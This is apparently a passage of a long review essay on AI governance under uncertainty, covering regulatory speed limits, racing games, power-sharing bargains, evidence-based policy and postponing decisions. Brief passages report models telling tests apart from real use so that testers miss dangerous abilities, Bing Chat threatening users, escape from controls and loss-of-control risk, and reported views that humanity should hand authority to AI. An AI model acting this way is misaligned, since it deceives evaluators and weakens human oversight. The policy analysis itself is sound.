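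The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit never does worse than that plan. If the company scales up to the limit, it is carrying out the plan. If it stops short, it must have found a reason for caution, and a reason strong enough to hold back a company that is too keen to scale up is also good enough for society.

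The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to ask for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains that asking might not work because developers who disagree with a regulator have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

Their other main result is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. Some of the others also reward the company for scaling up. A regulator would later want to drop those rewards, because without them the company would be more willing to stop after bad news.

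A speed limit partly answers the knowledge objection, because a government can adopt one early without claiming to know the right limit for 2030. But someone still has to measure the technology's scale, which the model represents with a single number. If the law measured scale by training computation, the limit would go out of date, as earlier compute thresholds did.

The "worst case" also covers only what the company might know and want, not how bad the technology might be. The regulator calculates the limit from its own beliefs, so if it wrongly thought the danger was remote, it would set the limit too high, and the guarantee would not protect against that mistake. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because later systems have done no significant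 harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

They add that slowing down can be useful even when nobody learns anything from it, because it gives researchers time to make the technology safer. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly urged developers in September to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His legislative proposals, published in November, include a speed limit on AI systems building better AI systems, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

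### Do the models fit superintelligence?

Both models have a single regulator whose decisions bind everyone who could build the technology. No government has that power over AI. If one country slows its companies down, a rival abroad may carry on, and the first country then loses some of the benefits without avoiding the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study such a race in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good, and each earns more when it is ahead. Progress at the frontier carries a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be countries, such as the United States and China.

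Suppose each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational. They will then go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where the risk outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it and stop too.

If the firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who would never stop, every possible outcome ends this way. A regulator in this position would gain more from a reliable way to see what its rival was doing than from a perfectly calculated speed limit on its own companies.

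The models also depend on people getting a useful warning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the warning is the disaster itself. Society survives it, and half the industries using the technology can escape it. Until then, each year without a disaster makes people more confident, even though the technology is becoming more capable. That confidence is reasonable for harms such as disinformation, which would probably appear gradually. It is a poor guide to superintelligence, because the good behaviour of weaker systems is little evidence of how a system that can do things they couldn't will behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster in effect happens when the technology crosses a threshold that nobody can see in advance.

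Koh and Sanguanmoo's result is less vulnerable to this problem, because it holds however the company learns, even if it learns nothing. But if neither building nor waiting revealed the danger in time, the regulator would never have reason to lower the cap, and an adaptive cap would be no better than a fixed one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all intellectual work, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, so a government waiting for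 clear signs of trouble could easily miss the period in which its decision mattered.

Gan's regulator wants to keep the monthly risk for the whole industry below about 5%, and can delay development by at most a year before a rival catches up, which gives it 30 months in total. Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take about 17. If it is only 57% as productive, the halvings take all 30 months and leave no time for development. If it is less productive than that, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

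Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and the regulator has to write the rule before finding out. Under Gan's main policy, the developer does only safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. The policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the figure the scenario assumes. At that level, it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity matched the assumed figure, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Evidence that productivity was that high would be very valuable, but only if it arrived before the year-long pause ended.

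## Which decisions gain from being made early?

A government cannot always make the same decision later with better information, although the case for waiting assumes it can. Two rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win it. Hiring experts and setting up a working regulator takes years, so a government has to start before it knows exactly what work they will do. And officials may never receive some information unless a law requires someone to collect it. These are good reasons to decide early, but the decisions still depend, some much more than others, on facts that nobody knows yet.

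### Bargains that disappear once the winner is known

Card players can usually agree on the rules before anyone deals, but afterwards each would argue for whatever suited their own hand. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied similar reasoning to constitutions. People choosing how a country will make decisions can't tell whether they will be in the majority or the minority on questions that come up decades later. Each therefore has a selfish reason to prefer rules they could live with in either position, so even people with opposed interests may agree. Buchanan later called this uncertainty about who will gain or lose by the rules the "veil of uncertainty".

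Buchanan and Tullock described ignorance that people really have and can lose, whereas John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about what people would choose if they did not know who they were. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, when either country might still have been the first to land people on the Moon. A government that had already landed there alone would have had less reason to give up any claim to it.

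Forethought applies the idea to superintelligence. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

A guaranteed fifth of the future and a one-in-five chance of all of it give the same share on average. A government prefers the guaranteed fifth only if the first part it gains matters more to it than the last, perhaps because the first part secures its survival. Suppose two rivals each value a share *s* of the future at √*s*. Each then values the whole future at 1, no share at 0, and a guaranteed fifth at about 0.45, the same as a 45% chance of the whole.

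A rival that believes it will win with probability *p* expects to get *p* from racing on. It will accept a guaranteed share only if

√s ≥ p, which means s ≥ p².

The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so a deal exists only if

p₁² + p₂² ≤ 1.

If two rivals are each 70% confident of winning, each needs at least 49% of the future, so they can agree on a division with 2% to spare, even though they can't both be right about their chances. At 80% confidence, each needs at least 64%, and no division will satisfy both. Equally confident rivals can agree only if their confidence is no higher than about 71%.

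The same formula shows that the room for agreement shrinks as one side pulls ahead, well before anybody has won. Suppose the rivals agree that one has a chance *p* of winning and the other 1 − *p*. After each has received the least it would accept, 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the future is left to bargain about. That share is half when the odds are even, 18% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 2% when it has a 99% chance.

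This result depends heavily on the square root. If the rivals valued each share in proportion to its size, a deal would require p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, and two governments that were both slightly overconfident could not reach one. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could create so much wealth that leaders would worry less about getting a slightly larger share. That is plausible for consumption but less so for military power, because a government that mainly wants to dominate its rival may care a great deal about the last few per cent.

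The example, however, leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose both rivals believe that racing brings a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves them with nothing, and that a deal would remove this danger. Racing is worth only (1 − d)p to each of them, and the two who are 80% confident can agree if *d* is at least about 12%. But both must believe the risk is that high, and estimates vary so widely that one government could easily believe it while the other did not.

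### Writing and enforcing such a bargain

Not knowing who will win helps the parties to agree, but they are also ignorant of what they would be sharing.

A treaty might promise the loser 20% of the profits from AI, or of the computing power, or of the votes in some joint body. If it divided profits and the winner's advantage turned out to be military, the winner might owe almost nothing. The rule would be misspecified, much like the Audio Home Recording Act, which charged royalties on one sort of recorder while people moved to another. The promise to respect sovereignty is easier to write, but a superintelligent system might be able to take over a government without anyone crossing a border. The parties could instead agree to share control by giving each a veto over how the winner uses its systems. They would then need to predict less about what will be valuable, but they would depend even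 more on the winner keeping its word.

It may be impossible to make the winner keep that promise. A government that expected to keep its own promise but expected its rival to break the same one should never sign, since it would give up part of the prize if it won and get nothing if it lost. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that limits on frontier AI development are hard to verify, which makes enforcing them fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Forethought hopes that advanced AI will provide new ways to verify agreements and make binding commitments. Those methods would have to exist, and both sides would have to trust them, before either was clearly ahead.

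Rivals could rely less on promises if each held something the other needed. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to keep power from concentrating. A similar arrangement between rivals would give the loser some leverage, at least until the winner learned to make the missing parts itself.

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning is also weaker for a race than for a constitution. They were thinking of rules for a long series of decisions, in which each person would win some and lose others. A race to superintelligence may have only one result, and the leading companies and governments already have opinions about who is ahead.

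Forethought's domestic example looks more promising. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will try harder to keep and extend it. An early rule against such a seizure needs relatively little foresight, because people have long experience of coups and know what they want to prevent. Courts and legislatures already exist to enforce the rule, but they have to act before they lose the power to do so.

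Early agreements may also last a long time, which makes them both attractive and risky. Forethought expects governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the terms of a new one might still apply when AI has made it practical to settle other star systems.

### Capacity that takes years to build

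Even a government with superintelligent advisers could not speed up some of its preparations. Forethought points out that new institutions can take years to negotiate, that people need time to learn, and that politicians serve fixed terms. It illustrates the shortage of time by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

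Winter and Bullock call their answer to this problem radical optionality. Governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it well if they have to. The argument makes four assumptions:

- Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
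- A technology with so much military importance will inevitably require some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The second assumption is essentially the first premise of the knowledge objection, and Winter and Bullock treat it as a reason to prepare for many possible futures.

Most of the proposed measures would get information to people who can understand it. Companies would publish their safety policies and give more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. Independent auditors would then check whether the policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The burden could be small. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The department dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order it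 was based on.

Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 specifically protects people whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, but an engineer on another team may be the first to notice a problem. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if their company has broken no law.

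Governments would test models themselves and help independent testing organisations to grow. They would hire more experts than their current duties require, to have staff available in an emergency. They could also keep a reserve of private-sector specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They also want better protection against the theft of models, because a government can't decide how to control a model if a foreign power already has a copy.

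Winter and Bullock think Congress should override state AI laws only after it has decided what should replace them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Although its supporters wanted less regulation, the moratorium would also have been an early rule, based on a guess that state laws would do more harm than good.

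### What preparation is worth

Winter and Bullock believe these measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They would let governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important invention would easily justify the money spent on a measure.

This arithmetic works only if the measure is unlikely to do comparable harm. A 5% chance that a future government would abuse a new power could outweigh the benefit. Winter and Bullock tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, so they and their critics disagree mostly about which measures are counterproductive.

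A stronger argument is that preparation makes waiting safer. The government in the earlier example has an 80% chance of writing a fitting rule if it has time and a 30% chance if it has to rush. If the chance of having time is 40%, waiting produces a fitting rule 50% of the time, which is no better than acting now. But if trained staff and well-tested drafts raised the government's chance when rushed to 50%, waiting would produce a fitting rule 62% of the time. Preparation would help less if the government was likely to have time anyway. With an 80% chance of having time, the same preparation would raise the figure only from 70% to 74%.

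People who expect governments to be rushed, as Ball does, should value preparation most, because it lets them leave the substantive rules for later without accepting all the risks of writing them in a panic.

Preparation still requires some guesses about the technology. Officials who spend five years learning to test finished models may have the wrong skills if models start to rewrite themselves after release. But experts can retrain, and a government with some experienced testers would adapt faster than one with none. Winter and Bullock admit that most of the effort would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The public would then have lost money, but much less than it would lose by living under a bad law for a generation.

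### Is it regulation by another name?

Winter and Bullock anticipate the complaint that giving regulators hammers might "lead them to hallucinate nails". They reply that their measures are not the kind of weighty powers that invite abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations but is less sure of this reply. Clark warns that a sufficiently motivated government tends to make a power far more forceful than its drafters intended.

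The reporting rule that the Commerce Department dropped is a mild example. The Biden administration based it on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Winter and Bullock give a more serious example, the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. They therefore do not recommend expanding emergency powers, even though a sudden AI disaster might call for them.

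Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks whether a proposed fix is aimed at the point where a risk arises or simply gives policymakers a big hammer labelled "AI". General capacity can hardly pass this test, because it is meant partly for risks that nobody has identified. A fire brigade would also have trouble passing, since nobody knows which house will burn, but it does know what kind of risk it is preparing for.

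*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raises more specific objections to compulsory government approval. It argues that established companies can absorb the cost of vetting much more easily than startups can, and that certifying a model as safe gives at most a false sense of security when even developers can't predict its failures. These are weak objections to hiring experts or protecting whistleblowers. They matter more for testing, because a government that already has a testing office may find it easy to make the office's approval compulsory.

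Political control of the office also matters. A reader responding to Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. A president could use such an agency more aggressively than Congress intended, or dismiss the experts it had spent years recruiting.

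### Is it too little?

People who want binding limits now have the opposite complaint, that preparation is too little. Winter and Bullock conceded in April 2026 that preparation may stop being sufficient if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures to preserve options "are not enough".

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, previously favoured transparency laws for much the same reasons that Ball gives for caution. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed legislation might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Amodei thinks this changed when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the most capable models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He now calls for independent testers to examine models above a compute threshold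 for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Winter and Bullock discuss the same model, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They note that a company could probably have legally released a similarly capable model without warning. They mention this to support whistleblower protection, but it also shows a gap in their strategy. Even if an employee had warned a well-informed official, the official might have had no legal power to delay the release.

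One way to fill the gap is an if-then rule, which a legislature passes in advance but takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock include such rules among their flexible measures. For example, a government might gain the power to delay a model's release if testers found that it could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The legislature wouldn't need to know when a model would gain this ability, but it would have to describe the ability well enough for testers to recognise it. That is feasible for a familiar danger like this one but much harder for one that nobody has imagined.

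Amodei also leaves some rules for later. He says AI may eventually need controls more like those on nuclear materials, but he doesn't propose them yet. This step-by-step approach works if dangers arrive one at a time, with enough time between them to pass a law. By his own account, governments' first actions are already at least a year behind the technology. Amodei also heads a company that could afford the tests, so he may find them less of a burden than a smaller competitor would.

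### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report does not recommend particular policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

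Collingridge's dilemma is about losing control of a technology as it spreads. The evidence dilemma can arise while the technology is still easy to control, because officials may not know whether they need to control it. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

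In September 2024, days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also said there was no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in American and European rules.

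Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from meeting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing knowledge.

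Companies have reasons not to produce evidence of risks voluntarily. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, since an opponent in a lawsuit could use the documents. Casper and his co-authors cite a case that Ford lost, in which the company's internal messages about risks counted against it. A company that follows this advice may have very little evidence to disclose even if a government later demands it.

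This is a strong reply to the knowledge objection. If Ball is right that lawmakers should learn more before they act, someone has to make sure the information exists.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote three statements without names and ask readers to guess who made them. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

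The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the opponents of SB 1047 were wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General's advisers had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. These cases are also famous because the warnings turned out to be right, and a fair comparison would have to include false alarms.

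*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes a similar point about the 17 researchers. Five of them had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect and did not disclose those ties in the article. They should have, and readers may reasonably check their argument more carefully. But the argument could still be right, and several of the policies they recommended would have burdened those companies.

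The space shuttle Challenger is a better historical example for superintelligence. It flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and the earlier successes had made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings. Each successful flight was evidence that the shuttle usually worked, but poor evidence about the risk of a rare failure. A regulator who looked only at past harm would have found none before the explosion.

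### Fifteen ways to learn more

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first deciding which risks matter most. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, have outsiders do the same, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. They would also document their security, their computing power and any procedures for shutting a model down. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make it easier to hold a company responsible for unusually poor practices.

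They then compared seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. Counting proposals as well as laws in force, the results were:

| Jurisdiction | Goals fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

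All six of Brazil's entries and both of the partial entries for the United States were only proposals. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none had given courts the power to compare companies' documents. The American position has since improved at state level, because California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with support from Amodei's company.

The comparison gives every goal the same weight, so Britain scores one out of 15 even though its government has one of the world's best AI testing institutes. It also measures what the law requires, which can differ from what officials learn. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that this duty depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, whose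 scope is legally uncertain. The definition covers incidents that lead to certain harms, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. On a literal reading, a company might not have to report a model that escaped its controls and was caught before it hurt anyone, even though this is the kind of warning regulators most need.

A rule designed to produce knowledge can also be badly specified. This usually does less harm than a mistake in a ban, because the result is that a company writes an unnecessary report or an official never receives a useful one. It can do serious harm if officials take the lack of reports as proof that nothing is wrong.

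Casper and his co-authors accept that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They see no problem in this, because legislators would be responding to what they had learned, and a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a fair answer when the reports reveal real dangers, but it doesn't fully address Clark's worry, since a government could use the same reports to put pressure on a company it disliked.

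### How far apart are the two sides?

The researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence also supported more transparency, a possible registry of capable models, and an early-warning system based on laboratory tests and reports of misuse. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would pair possible conditions, such as a model having a specific dangerous ability, with suitable policies. With such a blueprint, people who disagreed about whether a danger would arise could still agree in advance on what to do if it did.

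After his veto, Newsom commissioned a study co-led by Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17. The study, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compared AI with the internet, consumer products and energy, and concluded that governments often must make policy under uncertainty. It stressed transparency, independent audits and acting while there is an opportunity. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, lead authors on opposite sides of the dispute, both helped write the 2026 international safety report.

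They are therefore fairly close on the first step, although Casper and his co-authors criticize the 2024 article as vague about what regulators should require. They differ more about the evidence a government needs before it imposes binding limits. If proof means documented harm, no government could meet the standard for a catastrophe until one had happened. If laboratory tests can count, as the idea of an early-warning system implies, the standard is demanding but possible to meet, provided that models don't behave differently during tests.

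Even among decisions that share a reason for being made early, some require much more foresight than others:

| Decision | Why make it early? | How much does it depend on unknown facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rivals to share power or wealth | The leader loses its reason to sign as its lead grows | Heavily: the parties must specify what to share and find a way to bind the winner |
| Domestic limits on who can use AI to seize power | People who expect to gain power will resist the limits later | Moderately: the aim is familiar, but the methods of seizing power may be new |
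| Hiring experts and building the ability to test models | Recruitment and training take years | Slightly: some skills may go out of date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees may otherwise keep quiet about dangers | Very little |
| Duties to keep records and report incidents | Companies may otherwise never create the evidence | Slightly: legislators must define who reports and what counts as an incident |
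| Power to block a model after a set trigger | A dangerous model may appear faster than a legislature can act | Moderately for known dangers, heavily for new ones: someone must define the trigger and test for it |

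## Which decisions should be left for later, and who would make them?

Many decisions about superintelligence can wait. For example, nobody has to decide this year how to divide other star systems, and people who take up the question in ten years may have far better help with it.

### The case for postponing

*Which questions can’t we punt?* (that is, put off) makes this case for research. AI strategy researchers, who study how societies should handle advanced AI, have more questions than time. AI will eventually do much of their work, and more people will take an interest in the field, so whatever a researcher adds today may soon be a tiny part of the total. Work done now is therefore most useful if somebody needs the answer before that help arrives, or if it brings the help sooner.

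Today's researchers are responsible for the period until research capacity is 100 times greater, which will take about five years by the essay's guess, plus a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. Unless AI improves extremely suddenly, superintelligence will come after that period. Researchers should therefore assume that a question about superintelligence can wait unless they find a specific reason it can't.

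Looking ahead is also useful only up to a point, which the essay calls a "foresight horizon". A planner who imagined a good distant future and worked backwards to what people should do now would have to reason through several periods, each very different from the present and full of possibilities, so the conclusions would be hard to trust. The essay recommends looking only moderately far beyond the early period, perhaps to when the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

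The essay's examples of work to postpone include working out legal regimes for living with superintelligent agents, how to split up galaxies, and exactly how companies should respond when AI systems report on their own welfare. Nobody can say whether today's kinds of law will still matter when superintelligent agents exist. But rules for weaker AI systems can't wait. Research on which checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government can't wait either, because people would have to repair them beforehand. Even for a question that can wait, the essay advises a low-effort first attempt at an answer, in case the judgment about timing is wrong.

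### From research to binding decisions

Unlike a research question, a decision may not stay open if it is left for later. If no government decides who may own the minerals in an asteroid, a mining company could effectively settle the matter by starting to mine. Forethought expects governments to decide on asteroid mining soon, and thinks their choice could set a precedent for claims much further from Earth.

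In another respect, the case for postponing is stronger for binding decisions than for research, because later researchers can ignore a mistaken paper, while a mistaken treaty stays binding until its parties agree to change it. If today's researchers can't answer a question well enough to justify studying it, governments shouldn't write an answer into permanent law.

More research capacity also doesn't give a legislature more time. AI advisers could draft a hundred carefully argued bills overnight, but legislators would still have to read them, debate them and persuade voters.

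### Will the help arrive in time?

One reader of the essay calculated how much the prospect of AI help lowers the value of working on a question now. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on the question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing, working on it now is worth about half what it would be if no help were coming. This reduction often isn't enough to change a researcher's plans, since the best project on one subject can be worth more than twice the best project on another. If the chance of help is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth.

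The reader then assumed that the value of extra work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it. Suppose 12 researchers face two equally important questions. They must answer the first now, but there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to help with the second in time. Eight should work on the first and four on the second. If the chance of help were 90%, a team of 11 should split ten to one. Postponement is then a matter of degree, and questions that can probably wait still get some of the work.

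The reader gave several reasons why the help might come too late. AI might improve fastest inside a single company that doesn't use it for this kind of research, and outsiders might not have access to the best systems. AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. People might also need the answer sooner than expected, because persuading others of a new idea takes time.

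One of the essay's writers accepted the arithmetic but thought researchers should imagine that no help arrives and ask what would be useful then, instead of just discounting the value of their work. The writer also thought confidence above 90% could be reasonable, since people before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The reader still found it hard to be that confident about most questions. The Moon comparison fits the division of galaxies, which is very far off, better than it fits the law on AI agents, which companies already sell.

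Other readers pointed out that doing some of the work now teaches people to recognise good work, much as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do. That would help officials who later had to judge a long and persuasive report written by AI. Some preparations also have unavoidable delays. For example, better research could improve the design of a system for detecting new diseases, but building it would still take time.

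### What future AI could not put right

In Forethought's paper, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, spending more on searching for new drugs by hand has limited value. But they reject a broader argument for leaving almost everything until later, which holds that the only thing worth preparing for is alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

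MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest counterexample is that a small group of people might use AI that was not yet superintelligent to seize control of a country or an AI company. Later systems might work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control those systems too. They think this danger would come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because the AI would have willing human allies who already held some power.

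They also argue that today's choices will affect the quality of later advice. A company could train an AI adviser to confirm a politician's beliefs or to challenge them. It could also train the adviser to help with any scheme for personal advantage, or to refuse. Rules on procurement and data privacy might prevent officials from using the best systems, or officials might not trust those systems. So a later government could have much more information and still make a worse decision.

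Sometimes people can postpone one decision only by making another one early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. They suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or unless there is wide approval. Governments could then take more time to decide how to divide space, with help from superintelligent advisers.

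This assumes that the advisers will be trustworthy. In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee who believed the company was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If that is still true when superintelligence arrives, leaving the hard questions to it would be reckless.

### Who would decide later?

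Ball has a democratic argument for waiting as well as one about knowledge. He told Wiblin that government in a democratic society "is sort of meant to be reactive", since the people are supposed to want something first and the government to respond. A legislature elected in 2032 would represent voters who had lived with much more powerful AI, and it could respond to what they had learned. But this works only if the legislature still has the power to act on what voters want.

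Until governments act, AI companies make these decisions. The most important example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said in its filing to go public that each new version of its AI, Claude, directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei has said that "we may want limits" on the process and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limits should be.

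Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build a machine meant to replace human labour, and that the companies settled this without asking anyone. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might eventually have a say in the document that sets out Claude's values, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. He has also suggested that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology, which he called "the work of years". Lovely contrasts this with Amodei's view that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year; if both estimates are right, the oversight will come too late for the first decisions.

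Lovely also believes the public would vote against building such a machine, though nobody has tested this. Elected governments could have stopped the companies and have not. That is a weak form of consent, very different from a legislature studying the question and voting to go ahead.

A single state might take over the decision instead. Amodei worries that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. No such body has authority over AI companies today, so its supporters would have to get governments to create it and agree to obey it before the decisions came up.

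The worked example on waiting assumed that the same government would decide now or later. A permanent rule was worth 50 if the government set it now, and 80 on average if the government waited and then had leisure to decide. Suppose there is a chance *c* that somebody else takes control in the meantime and makes a rule for their own benefit, which is worth nothing to everyone else. If leisure is guaranteed, waiting is worth 80(1 − *c*), so deciding now is better if *c* is above 37.5%. If the chance of leisure is only 60%, waiting is worth 60(1 − *c*), and deciding now is better if *c* is above about 17%.

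This calculation assumes that the early rule would bind whoever took control. If they could ignore it, the early rule would be worth 50(1 − *c*), and *c* would no longer affect the choice. The risk of a worse decision-maker is therefore a reason to act early only if the rule would restrain that person or make it harder for them to take control.

### Should the later decision-maker be an AI?

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

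Supporters of this view say that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They argue that people should likewise drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

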